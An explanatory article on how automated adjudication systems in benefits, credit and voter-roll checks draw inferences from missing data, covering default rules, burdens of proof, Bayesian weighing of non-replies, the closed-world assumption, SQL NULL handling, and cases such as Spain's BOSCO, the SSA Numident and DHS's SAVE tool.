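# Inferences from absence and missing data in automated adjudication

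## What automated adjudication is and what can be missing from it

In automated adjudication, software wholly or largely makes decisions about people's rights, benefits or liabilities. Much of it happens in public administration. US federal agencies alone adjudicate millions of cases a year, according to ACUS's *Statement of Principles for Administrative Adjudication* (2024), a draft from the body that advises those agencies on procedure. The cases include applications for benefits and licences, and enforcement against people suspected of breaking the law. Private organisations adjudicate too, for instance when a bank's software refuses a loan.

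Such software often acts on the absence of information. A claimant may not answer a letter, a wage file may have no entry for a worker, or a search may return nothing. Each is a non-observation, which is a signal that the system looked for or expected but did not get. It may reflect something about the person, or only something about the post, the filing or the search.

### From fixed rules to language models

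The simplest systems apply rules that people wrote in advance. An Australian government guide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), gives the example of a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. In the 1980s and 1990s, developers of "legal expert systems" went further and encoded statutory rules as decision trees. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems worked well with bright-line tests, such as twenty weeks of employment, and badly with vague standards. They did have the advantage of deferring instead of guessing when a required fact was unavailable.

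A risk score comes from a statistical model that compares a person with earlier cases and produces a number, such as the probability that the person will repay a loan or that a benefit file contains an error. A blank does not usually stop the model. The model needs a value for every input, so its developer has to choose what a blank will count as.

The newest systems are language models, which learn from large bodies of text and produce written answers, and agents, which are language models that can also run searches and operate other software. Afane and colleagues report that Colorado's labor department has piloted AI tools for the staff who decide unemployment claims, and that New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects fuller information at the start of a claim. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international arm (AAA-ICDR, 2025) opened an "AI arbitrator"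 for construction disputes argued on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews each outcome, and the tool had issued no award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

### Deciding and selecting

Some automated systems make decisions, while others only select cases for a person to review. In Scotland's child payment, a computer checks the award criteria and can grant the benefit with no human involved. Mygov.scot's *Automated decision making* explains that the Scottish government uses automation only where the outcome favours the claimant. A missing record may therefore delay an award but cannot cause an automatic refusal.

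Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes tools that three US states have bought to select cases for review in SNAP, the federal food assistance program. Michigan's tool checks cases for inconsistencies before approval. In three months it made 17,500 reviews and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or less than nine dollars a review. Nevada's tool gives potential errors a risk score so that caseworkers can start with the most likely ones, and West Virginia has bought the same product. Officials in all three states say that staff still make the decisions. Michigan has not disclosed how often its tool flags a case wrongly.

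The line between the two is less firm than those assurances suggest. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the argument of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The referring court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Under the ICO's draft British guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, training and information to change the outcome in every case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough.

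The same guidance excludes from "decisions" the mechanical application of a simple rule that a human has already set. Under that definition, a program that stops a payment whenever a deadline passes might not be making a decision. This is too narrow for studying missing signals, because the claimant loses the money whether or not stopping the payment counts as a decision.

Selection also matters in practice because only flagged claimants get a letter, so only they can fail to answer it.

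### Five kinds of non-observation

| Kind | Everyday example | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing record | The state's wage file holds nothing for a waiter who worked all spring | The restaurant filed its return late |
| No reply to a notice | A tenant does not send back the yearly form for housing support | The form went to her previous address |
| Inactivity | A savings account shows no transactions for three years | The owner is saving |
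| Lost sensor signal | A curfew tag stops transmitting at night | The battery ran down |
| Empty search | A clerk looks for a birth certificate and finds none | The clerk typed "Katherine" and the register has "Catherine" |

A missing record and a search that fails to find an existing record look the same on a screen but need different remedies. If a waiter's wages are not in the file, somebody has to ask the restaurant, whereas a better search would find a birth certificate that is already in the register. When the UK tax authority stopped Child Benefit for families who seemed to have emigrated, the records of their journeys home were incomplete.

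Inactivity differs from an unanswered notice because nobody asked the saver anything. A curfew tag, by contrast, normally transmits all the time, so if the signal stops, the monitoring company knows to the minute when it stopped, but not why.

### Why agencies act on silence

Eligibility for weekly benefits depends on facts that change, and the recipient is usually the first to know of a change. If an agency had to keep paying until recipients answered its letters, anyone whose circumstances had improved would have a reason not to reply. Some people who do not reply have found work, left the country or died. Stopping payments early also keeps an ineligible person from building up a larger debt.

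Gilman (2020) notes in *How algorithms intended to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* that the improper payment rate in US unemployment insurance was 10.6% in 2019, though estimates of deliberate fraud were much lower. SNAP's error rate, which counts underpayments as well as overpayments, was 10.62% in fiscal 2025. Under a recent federal law, most states with a rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs themselves. A finance commentator quoted by Blake criticizes this incentive because the main rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly denied. A state that cuts off too many silent claimants could therefore see its error rate fall.

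Agencies also have to reach a decision. In a benefit case, the UK Tribunals held that an authority can always decide a claim even if the evidence never arrives, if necessary by drawing an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion against a party based on that party's silence or failure to produce evidence.

### One unanswered letter in three roles

Carol Denning, an invented claimant, is a warehouse packer who lost her job and draws unemployment benefit in an American state. In her fifth week, the agency runs a data match, a comparison of records about the same person from different sources, against the National Directory of New Hires. The directory shows that a garden centre hired her two weeks ago. She has claimed benefit for both weeks and declared no earnings. The agency writes to ask whether she has started work, gives her ten days to reply, and hears nothing. In fact, the garden centre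 withdrew the job before her first shift, and she has not seen the letter, which went to a flat she has left.

Denning's silence can serve first as evidence, which means it changes the probability of a fact. Suppose six in ten claimants who have gone back to work ignore such letters, and three in ten of the others do. Silence then doubles the odds that she is working. If the agency had put the chance at one in two, it should now put it at two in three, which still leaves a one in three chance that she earned nothing.

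The letter can also trigger a default rule, which attaches a consequence to not replying, whatever the facts are. The US Department of Labor's 2017 guidance, *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, allowed a state to stop payment to someone in her position for failing to respond. The state first had to warn her of the consequence, give her reasonable time, and issue a determination she could appeal. It could not stop payment on the ground that she was working until it had verified the match and established the facts. Payment stopped under the default rule can resume when she replies.

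Default rules for unanswered notices vary in severity. The Massachusetts unemployment agency, DUA, cites a federal handbook that requires a written notice to warn that the agency will decide on the information on file if it receives no reply by a set date. The US Department of Labor allows harsher terms for identity checks, where the notice must warn that failing to reply could lead to both a denial and a finding that the person must repay benefits already paid.

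Finally, silence can leave a party unable to meet its burden of proof, the duty to prove a fact or lose on it. The agency now wants back the money for weeks three and four. Under the 2017 guidance, her failure to reply was not enough to show that it had overpaid her. If the garden centre did not reply either, and the agency had only a total for the quarter, it could not prove an overpayment for any particular week. It could if the garden centre supplied her earnings for each week and she did not contest them. Unlike a default rule, which applies because of the silence itself, a burden of proof is applied to whatever evidence exists at the end, so another source may fill the gap.

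Deciding who carries the burden of proof is often the hard part. In the House of Lords case *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004), a man in Northern Ireland had claimed help with his brother's funeral costs. His entitlement depended partly on whether his other siblings were receiving benefits, which he did not know because the family had been out of touch for over 20 years. A tribunal held that he had to prove it and had failed. The Lords disagreed, and Lady Hale reasoned that an unknown fact should generally count against whichever side had not done all it reasonably could to discover it. The department could have looked the siblings up from their names and dates of birth, but had never asked him for the dates. If both sides have done their part and the fact is still unknown, the claimant bears the consequence when it concerns a condition of entitlement, and the department bears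 it when it concerns an exception. One argument for the department was that paying claims without basic information invites abuse, more through carelessness than dishonesty.

None of the three roles amounts to fraud. A fraud finding requires a false statement or concealment and some basis for concluding what the person knew. Massachusetts DUA (2015) required staff to identify each material fact and to state why the person knew, or reasonably should have known, that the information was wrong. Denning made her declarations before the agency wrote to her, so her failure to answer cannot be the false statement, and it is very weak evidence of what she knew when she made them. The federal guidance barred automated fraud findings because such findings require judgments of credibility and intent.

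A badly designed system can still turn a missing reply into a finding of fraud, one step at a time. Suppose the software has a single field for the result of an inquiry. When the deadline passes without a reply, the program closes the inquiry against the claimant, which is correct for this week's payment. But the closed inquiry keeps its original label, "unreported earnings". A second program reads the label and calculates an overpayment, and a third adds the penalty for misrepresentation, because earnings that never existed now have the same code as earnings that a claimant hid. The system has then recorded fraud without anyone examining what she knew. The best-known real case is Michigan's unemployment system, which by Gilman's account did not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes. The remedy is for the software to have separate fields for the reply, the payment, the facts and the intent,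 each with its own evidence.

Afane and colleagues propose a stricter principle for AI systems, under which facts nobody has stated remain unknown and missing information favours neither party. This seems right for a fact that nobody has asked about, but it discards some evidence when a person hasn't answered a letter that most honest people would have answered. How much it discards depends on how often honest people fail to answer.

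### Where a gap can enter

A decision such as Denning's passes through seven stages, and a gap can enter at any of them.

The agency collects facts from forms and employers. It may itself cause a gap, as in *Kerr*, where the claim form did not ask for relatives' dates of birth. Detail is also lost when the facts are stored. An employer knows what it paid each week, but a file of quarterly totals cannot show which weeks a person worked. A blank field may not show whether the answer was "none" or nobody asked.

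Matching can miss a person whose name or number differs between two files, or link her to a stranger's record. The US Department of Labor therefore required states to verify a match with the employer or the claimant, and did not accept a second database as verification.

The state next had to notify the claimant. A letter can go astray, so the department expected states to try e-mail or telephone where they had the details, and to document the attempts. If a match came on a Tuesday in week five, the state had until the Friday of week six to find the claimant ineligible or pay her. That left just enough time for a letter giving her ten days to respond. A state that gave claimants the 30 days in federal computer-matching law could not finish in time and had to keep paying in the meantime.

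At the scoring stage, a model may take a missing reply as an input, and the resulting score does not show whether the reply was missing because of a problem with the post. At the decision stage, the software or an official has to decide the case with whatever has arrived, and may stop inquiring once the waiting period ends.

Appeals are meant to catch errors, but they depend on the claimant knowing about the decision. If the agency posts Denning's determination to her old flat, she will miss the appeal deadline too. Her file will then show two failures to respond, which an official could easily take for a pattern, although both were caused by an out-of-date address.

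## When a missing signal is evidence, and how strong

An official who finds two unanswered letters in Denning's file has to decide how strongly they suggest that Denning is ineligible. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in light of new information, shows how to work this out from the rates at which ineligible and eligible people ignore such letters.

### The likelihood ratio

Let H be the hypothesis that a claimant is ineligible, and P(H) its probability before the agency writes to her. P(H | no signal) is its probability once the deadline has passed without a reply. By Bayes' theorem,

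P(H | no signal) = P(no signal | H) × P(H) / P(no signal)

The same equation holds for the rival hypothesis, "not H", with the same denominator. Dividing one equation by the other removes the denominator and leaves

P(H | no signal) / P(not H | no signal) = [P(no signal | H) / P(no signal | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The term on the left is the odds on H after the silence, and the term at the far right is the odds before it. Between them is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the silence under H divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis. The silence favours H if this ratio is above one and the rival if it is below one. If the ratio is exactly one, the odds don't change and the silence is not evidence, even if it looks suspicious.

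Suppose an agency writes to 10,000 claimants, of whom 5% are ineligible. As in Denning's case, 60% of the ineligible claimants and 30% of the eligible ones ignore the letter.

| | Ignore the letter | Reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Eligible | 2,850 | 6,650 | 9,500 |
| All | 3,150 | 6,850 | 10,000 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.30, or 2, so silence doubles the odds of ineligibility from 1:19 to 2:19. The probability is then 300 out of 3,150, or about 9.5%. Ineligible claimants are twice as likely to ignore the agency's letters, but if the agency cut off everyone who ignored them, it would be wrong in about nine cases out of ten. Whether a 9.5% chance justifies any action depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The same ratio raised Denning's probability of ineligibility to two in three only because the data match had already put it at one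 in two.

### Detection probability

How much a missing record proves depends mainly on the detection probability, the chance that the source would have recorded the signal if the fact were true. Call it d, and let f be the chance that the signal appears even though the fact is false. A missing signal then multiplies the odds against the fact by

(1 − f) / (1 − d)

If a payroll register records 99% of jobs and never lists a job that does not exist, d is 0.99 and f is zero, so a missing entry multiplies the odds against employment by 100. An even chance that a person had a job would fall to about 1%. If the register recorded only half of all jobs, a missing entry would double the odds against employment, and the even chance would fall to one in three.

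The formula also applies to the letter, where the signal of eligibility is a reply. Of eligible claimants, 70% reply, compared with 40% of ineligible ones, so silence doubles the odds of ineligibility (0.6 / 0.3). This is a poor test because 30% of eligible claimants don't reply.

False entries weaken the evidence from a missing record less than the evidence from an entry. Suppose 5% of people without a job have an entry anyway, as Denning did after the garden centre withdrew its offer. A missing entry still multiplies the odds against employment by 95, whereas an entry multiplies the odds in favour by only about 20. This register is therefore better at showing that people are out of work than that they have a job. By contrast, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) note in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that a positive result from many clinical and psychological tests is more convincing than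 a negative one.

The relevant detection probability is the one for jobs like the person's on the day of the search, and an average over all jobs can mislead. A register that holds 99% of all jobs may hold only 60% of jobs in small restaurants, so for a waiter in one the multiplier would be 2.5 instead of 100. If his employer has not yet filed its return for the spring, the detection probability for his spring wages is zero, and the missing record is no evidence about whether he earned them.

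### The slogan about absence of evidence

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld used in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, is false as a general rule. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) gives a short proof. Whether a hypothesis H is true or false, the probabilities of seeing a sign and of not seeing it add up to one. So if the sign is more probable when H is true than when H is false, its absence is more probable when H is false. An essay on the website Read the Sequences reaches the same result from the fact that the initial probability of H is a weighted average of its probabilities after seeing the sign and after not seeing it. If one is higher than the average, the other must be lower. In the letters example, silence raises the probability of ineligibility from 5% to 9.5%,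 and a reply lowers it to 2.9%.

The proof holds only if somebody has looked for the sign and takes into account whatever else they know about how it could go missing. Stephens's example is a cabin in the snow. If there are no bear tracks around it, that is evidence that no bear has come by, unless a friend who always covers up bear tracks is staying there. An agency has the same problem if its post room loses replies. Michael Strevens's *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008) sets aside the case of a fossil expedition whose truck broke down on the way, because a search that never happened is no evidence about fossils. *On the Absence of Evidence* (2015), by the legal philosopher Giovanni Tuzet, distinguishes knowing that there are no footprints in the snow from not knowing whether there are any.

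Even when a search is complete, finding nothing can have a likelihood ratio close to one. Tuzet describes *United States v. Fuesting* (1988), in which the government had found a marijuana field on a man's land and charged him with intending to sell the crop. He wanted his banker and his attorney to testify that his accounts and tax returns showed no large sums. The judge excluded the testimony because there were too many other plausible explanations for the absence of large sums. A dealer who kept his proceeds in cash would have had much the same bank statements as an innocent man.

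Logic textbooks usually class the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. It infers that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Douglas Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) defends many everyday uses of it but counts the Salem witchcraft trials among the abuses. Tuzet quotes this form of the argument from later work by Walton and two co-authors: if A were true, we would know it; we do not know it; therefore A is not true. Tuzet objects that the first premise is ambiguous. It could mean that we would know A after a complete investigation, in which case the argument rests on the results of that investigation, or that we would know A now, which nobody can guarantee.

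The detection probability removes most of this difficulty, because it replaces "we would know" with a number, and the conclusion weakens as that number falls. It also explains why arguments of the same form can differ so much in strength. Hahn and Oaksford compare "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with the claim that a drug is not toxic because tests found no toxic effects. The argument about ghosts is weak because we have no test that would reliably detect a ghost and little reason to expect one, whereas a proper drug trial would probably have detected a toxic effect.

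### Repeated silence through one channel

A second unanswered letter may add less evidence than the first. If the two letters were independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would raise the chance that the claimant is ineligible from 5% to about 17%. But if the address is wrong, the second letter will go unanswered whether or not she is eligible, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence.

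The agency usually does not know whether a claimant's address is right. Suppose it is wrong for 20% of eligible claimants and 20% of ineligible ones. For the overall rates of silence to be the same as before, 50% of the ineligible claimants who receive a letter must ignore it, compared with 12.5% of the eligible ones. Suppose also that claimants who receive the letters decide independently each time whether to answer. The chance that a claimant who has answered none of the letters is ineligible is then as follows.

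| Unanswered letters | Treating each letter as an independent test | Allowing for wrong addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 5.6% |

An agency that multiplied the ratios would conclude after five unanswered letters that the claimant was probably ineligible, when the true chance is hardly higher than at the start. Most people who receive the letters eventually answer one, including most of the ineligible. Those who don't answer are mainly people with wrong addresses, who in this example are no more likely than anyone else to be ineligible. If ineligible people move house more often, a wrong address is itself some evidence of ineligibility. If 30% of their addresses were wrong, against 20% for eligible claimants, the ratio would settle at 1.5 however many letters the agency sent.

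The agency learns more by finding out what happened to the first letter than by sending a second. In the original example, if the post office returns the letter undelivered, the chance of ineligibility is still 5%. If the agency can confirm that it arrived, the ratio for that silence rises to 0.5 / 0.125, or 4, and the chance of ineligibility rises to 17.4%. A telephone call is a better second test than another letter because it can fail for different reasons, although a phone number taken from the same old form as the address may well be out of date too. Similarly, if two databases copy their wage data from one employer's return, a blank in both is little more informative than a blank in one.

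### How people weigh negative evidence

Hahn and Oaksford also tested whether ordinary judgements follow this pattern. In their first experiment, reported in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004), people found negative arguments less convincing than positive ones, and an argument from 50 tests more convincing than one from a single test.

A follow-up study, *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005), varied the source of the evidence instead of the amount. Seventy-three students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues in which one character tried to persuade another about subjects such as the privatisation of public transport. They then rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should be. Arguments from a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, while those from a poor source,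 such as passers-by in a television street interview, averaged 3.21. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27, a much smaller but statistically significant difference. Ratings were also slightly higher when the listener's initial belief was stronger. The study tests reasoning from silence only loosely, because a speaker who argues that privatisation is not beneficial may be citing a finding rather than the lack of one.

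Hahn and colleagues' second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, comes closer to the problem of a missing record. It concerned what philosophers call epistemic closure, or how far a source contains everything it should. The researchers illustrate the idea with a staff picnic whose organiser reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied yet, this is no reason to expect Smith. Confidence that he is coming should rise with the number of replies, and if everyone has replied, he must be coming. The participants judged inferences from a library catalogue, a train timetable, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. In all four settings, they were more convinced by a direct statement that something was true than by an inference from what the source left out.

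How much weight participants gave an omission depended on the source and on the direction of the inference. In the library case, they gave an average rating of 6.16 to the inference that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue did not say it was absent. They gave only 4.0 to the inference that a book was not there because the catalogue did not say it was, although textbooks treat this form of inference as the more respectable one.

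*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) reports two later experiments in which people could also tell a coincidental gap in data from a meaningful one, roughly as a simple Bayesian model predicts. None of these experiments shows that a caseworker would judge the size of the effect correctly. The Cardiff participants rated how convinced somebody ought to be rather than estimating probabilities, and they did not have to judge several missing signals with a common cause.

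### When nobody knows the probabilities

The main objection to these calculations is that the response rates are invented, and that a real agency seldom knows them. Strevens makes this objection most carefully, in a reply to the philosopher of science Elliott Sober. Sober accepted that absence of evidence is evidence of absence, but he read the slogan denying this charitably, as a claim that such evidence is often very weak. Both discuss a search for a fossil intermediate between two species. If the expedition finds one, everyone can agree that the intermediate form existed, because a form that never existed leaves no fossils. If it finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the expedition was to find a fossil of a form that did exist. That likelihood depends on how the animals lived, whether any of them fossilised and whether the fossils ended up where the expedition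 dug, and scientists may reasonably disagree about each of these.

Strevens concludes that the slogan makes sense as a claim about objective evidence. Scientists can agree that an empty dig is evidence against the existence of the intermediate form. But unless they agree on how strong that evidence is, they cannot tell whether the form never existed or they have not looked hard enough. Strevens was interpreting the slogan, not defending it, and thought the view behind it might go "a little too far".

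In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Matthew Brewer criticises the view that absence counts as evidence when finding evidence was highly expected. He objects that researchers who study the distant past use absences even though they seldom have high expectations of finding anything. This criticism does not defeat the likelihood ratio, which requires only that the two probabilities differ, though the evidence it yields in such cases will be weak. Brewer proposes that an absence is useful because it prompts researchers to investigate the auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions on which a test relies. When a letter goes unanswered, the obvious assumption to investigate is that the address was right.

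Agencies are in a better position than fossil hunters because they can measure most of what they need. An agency could interview a random sample of the claimants it wrote to, establish who was eligible, and count how many of the eligible and ineligible claimants had ignored the letter. It could test a payroll register by looking up a sample of workers whose payslips it had already seen.

Without such a study, the agency can still put an upper limit on the share of silent people who are ineligible. In the example of the 10,000 letters, 3,150 people did not answer. If the agency's audits suggest that 500 of the 10,000 are ineligible, then at most 500 of the silent people are, or 15.9%, even if every ineligible person ignored the letter. If the audits missed half the ineligible people and the true number is 1,000, the limit is 32%. In either case, silence alone cannot make ineligibility more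 likely than not. The limit is the share of claimants who are ineligible divided by the share who did not answer. It is no help when the first share is larger than the second, as it may be among people a data match has already picked out.

The agency can also work backwards from the conclusion it wants. To raise a 5% chance of ineligibility to 50%, silence would need a likelihood ratio of 19. Even if every ineligible claimant stayed silent, no more than one in 19 eligible claimants could do so. A trial mailing to people known to be eligible would test whether that is realistic. The same check applies to the cards Ohio sends to people who have stopped voting. An unreturned card is strong evidence of a move only if people who have not moved nearly always return theirs.

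For the payroll register, it is sensible to test a range of detection probabilities, say from 90% to 99.5%. If the person was as likely as not to have had a job before the search, a missing entry lowers that chance to between 9% and 0.5%, so "probably not employed" holds throughout the range. But if their payslips had already put the chance at 90%, a missing entry lowers it to between 47% and 4%. The official then needs to get a better estimate of the register's coverage or call the employer.

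Sometimes it is uncertain even which hypothesis the evidence supports. *Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence in an appeal case* describes a dispute over audio evidence, in which the prosecution's hypothesis was scraping and the defence's was rubbing. The expert had not said how likely two sounds were to resemble each other if different activities had caused them. The evidence could support either side, depending on that probability. An unanswered letter can be ambiguous in the same way, since a person who is defrauding an agency may answer every letter promptly to avoid attention. If ineligible claimants ignored only 20% of letters and eligible ones still ignored 30%, an unanswered letter would lower the chance of ineligibility from 5% to about 3.4%.

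## How databases turn "unknown" into "no"

A payroll register that holds 90% of all jobs and one that holds 99.5% look the same on a caseworker's screen. Few databases store an estimate of what they miss, so the programs that search them usually apply a fixed rule to an empty result.

### Closed and open worlds

The simplest such rule is the closed-world assumption, which treats anything a database does not record as true as false. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter illustrated it with an airline's data in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). If no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the flight is assumed not to. In effect, the assumption sets the detection probability to one, so a missing entry counts as proof that the connection doesn't exist.

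Formally, the closed-world assumption adds "not P" for every simple statement P that does not follow from the database. Reiter's second example has four teachers, three students and a list of who teaches whom. The list shows that teachers a and b teach student B. If someone asks who does not teach B, a closed-world system answers c and d. An open-world system treats whatever the database neither states nor implies as unknown, so it returns nobody, because no entry rules out that c or d teaches B. It could answer "c and d" only if somebody had also entered the negative facts. The example has eight negative facts and four positive ones, and in a real register the negative facts would outnumber the positive ones many times over.

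Reiter warned that leaving out the negative facts "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", but he thought most applications justified that assumption. It is justified for an airline's own timetable, because the airline decides which flights exist, but not for a wage file, because the file depends on what employers report.

The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a file records that one of two brothers received a grant, but not which one. The file doesn't prove that the elder received it, or that the younger did, so under the assumption neither did, which contradicts the record. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose rules never conclude "this or that". But a database without contradictions can still be wrong, as a wage file missing half of all jobs would be.

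Keith Clark's *Negation as Failure* (1978) described a corresponding rule that lets a program infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. The rule in effect treats the conditions listed in the database as the only ones. If the database lists carers and students as exempt from a charge, the program concludes that nobody else is. A search that stops because a server timed out does not satisfy Clark's rule, since some possible proofs remain untried, but a carelessly written program returns "false" anyway.

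These defaults save work when everyone knows about them. In an example from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a user lists only the switches that are up and the circuit breakers that are broken, and the program assumes that all other switches are down and all other breakers work. A benefit form that tells applicants to leave a box blank if they have no income uses the same convention.

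### From a blank field to a refusal

SQL, the standard language for querying databases, marks a missing value as NULL, and a comparison with NULL gives "unknown" rather than true or false. Combining an unknown condition with a true one by "and" gives unknown, while combining it with a false one gives false.

SQL's WHERE clause keeps only the rows for which a condition is true, so it drops the unknown cases along with the false ones. Someone with no recorded income will therefore be missing both from a list of people with incomes of €15,000 or less and from a list of people with higher incomes.

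Suppose an electricity discount is available to people who have an income of €15,000 or less and moved to the region at least a year ago. A computer program grants it if both conditions are true and otherwise refuses it.

| Applicant | Income | Moved to region | Both conditions met? | Program's decision | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | €9,000 | 2015 | True | Grant | Grant |
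| Bruno | €31,000 | 2012 | False | Refuse | Refuse |
| Carla | Blank | 2018 | Unknown | Refuse | Ask about income |
| Dario | €11,000 | Blank | Unknown | Refuse | Ask about residence |
| Elsa | €31,000 | Blank | False | Refuse | Refuse |

The mistake is in the word "otherwise", which covers both "false" and "unknown". Refusing Carla and Dario is over-closure, which means answering "no" when the evidence is too incomplete to rule the fact out. Elsa's refusal is correct despite the blank, because her income disqualifies her wherever she has lived. Delaying her case over the missing date would be under-closure, which means answering "unknown" when the evidence justifies "no".

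Carla's blank may come from a join, which combines two tables by pairing rows with the same tax number. If the tax file has no row for her, an inner join drops her from the results, and she gets no decision. A left join keeps her and puts NULL in the income column. But that column would also be NULL if the tax office had her on file and had not yet assessed her income, so the caseworker can't tell whether to look for a wrong tax number or wait for the assessment.

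Programmers often replace NULL with zero so that later calculations will run. Carla would then get the discount, although nobody knows whether she qualifies. In an unemployment claim that requires a minimum of past earnings, the same zero would lead to a refusal. Placeholder dates can have equally arbitrary effects. If the system stores Dario's missing date as 1 January 1900, it will calculate that he has lived in the region for more than a century and treat him as qualified, whereas 31 December 9999 would put his arrival in the future and disqualify him. Later programs cannot distinguish these values from real ones unless another field records the substitution.

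People outside an agency usually cannot see which of these choices its software makes. Spain's BOSCO program checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish transparency organisation, reported that the program was turning down people entitled to the discount, and asked for its source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts agreed. In September 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that Civio should have access. The ruling did not settle how BOSCO treats a missing income figure. The code is the best place to find out, because a written description of the rules may well leave out an "otherwise" like the one in the table.

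### Declaring what a database covers

Most administrative files are complete for some people and periods and incomplete for others, so neither assumption suits the whole file. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey by Simon Razniewski and colleagues, covers ways for a database to declare which parts are complete. Let D be the database as it stands, and D* an ideal version with nothing missing. A completeness statement for a query Q asserts that

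Q(D) = Q(D*)

Suppose the agency that runs a wage file declares it complete for all restaurants in a district up to the end of March. If a search finds no February wages for a waiter at one of those restaurants, the program can answer "no", but if it finds no April wages, it has to answer "unknown".

The survey also covers cardinality assertions, which state how many entries there should be. If a household has three children and the file contains two birth certificates, one is missing. If it contains three, the program can safely conclude there is no fourth child. Razniewski and colleagues also argue that open-world databases need explicit negative entries. A caseworker who has confirmed that a claimant has no second job could record that fact, so a later program doesn't have to infer it from a blank.

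All of this depends on the declarations being true. If one restaurant files its March return late, the completeness statement is false, and the program will give a wrong "no" that appears more reliable than one given without the statement.

### Social Security numbers with no date of death

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) has a file called the Numident, with a record for every Social Security number it has issued. In 2025, Elon Musk shared a table that appeared to come from this file. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, it showed about 20 million people over 100 with no known death, including 1.3 million in their 150s. Some people took it as evidence that the government was paying benefits to the dead.

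That conclusion assumes that SSA treats anyone without a recorded date of death as alive and therefore pays them. An audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), had already shown that this is false. It counted 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier whose Numident records had no death information, and only about 44,000 of them, or 0.2%, were receiving payments. About 13.3 million of the 18.9 million would have been older than the oldest known living person. The Census Bureau estimated that 86,000 US residents were 100 or older, so paying 44,000 people of that age is not suspicious in itself.

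Someone receiving benefits may have an implausible age on record because their birth date was recorded incorrectly. A 2015 audit quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Feds Have Social Security Numbers for 6.5 Million 112 Year Olds* found 266 people receiving benefits under Social Security numbers with recorded birth dates before June 1901. Only 13 were likely to be that old. Discrepancies in the Social Security Administration's records indicated that the other 253 were born later.

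SSA often had the missing information elsewhere in its records. The 2023 audit found about 1.7 million people with more than one Social Security number whose deaths SSA had entered under one number but not another. For another 623,000, SSA had stopped paying benefits and entered the death in its payment records without copying it to the Numident.

The gaps cause harm, though mostly outside SSA's own payments. Federal agencies and banks use a list of deaths drawn from the Numident to detect fraud. The list covered about 137 million people in January 2023. If nearly all of the 18.9 million are dead, it includes at most 88% of the number holders who have died, and a bank that treats anyone not listed as alive will miss some stolen identities. The 2015 audit began after a man opened bank accounts under several numbers, two of which belonged to people born in 1886 and 1893.

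SSA declined to fill in the missing deaths. It said the work would cost between $5.5 million and $9.7 million, would do little for its own programs, and might lead it to record living people as dead. The auditors thought this risk was small for people born in the 1800s who had not worked or received benefits for more than 50 years. They were also inferring from missing records, but the absence was better evidence here because SSA pays the benefits itself and receives reports of earnings, so it would probably have had some trace of a living person over half a century.

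### Checking voters' citizenship

The Department of Homeland Security runs SAVE, a tool it had used mainly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the department added Social Security data so that states could check whole voter rolls at once. The Texas Tribune (2026), in a joint investigation with ProPublica, reported that SAVE first checks the Social Security Administration's citizenship data. If that data lists a voter as a noncitizen, SAVE searches other databases, but it may not find the person's more recent records there.

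SSA's citizenship data are often missing or out of date. About a quarter of its records do not indicate citizenship, according to CBPP, a US policy institute. MALDEF, a Latino civil rights organisation, cites a 2006 audit which estimated that SSA listed 3.3 million citizens as noncitizens because they had become citizens after getting their Social Security numbers and had not updated their records. Those entries were correct when SSA made them, but treating them as current applies the closed-world assumption to changes of status, because it assumes that no naturalisation happened if none was recorded.

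SAVE has a separate result for some unknown cases. *Optimizing SAVE*, a notice from USCIS, the DHS branch that runs the tool, says that users will be told to resubmit with more information if a search by Social Security number finds no record. ProPublica reported that, by late August 2025, SAVE had identified 96.3% of the voters it checked as citizens and 0.04% as noncitizens, and that it could not find another 3.1% or needed more information about them. An outdated entry is more dangerous here than a missing one because it produces a definite answer.

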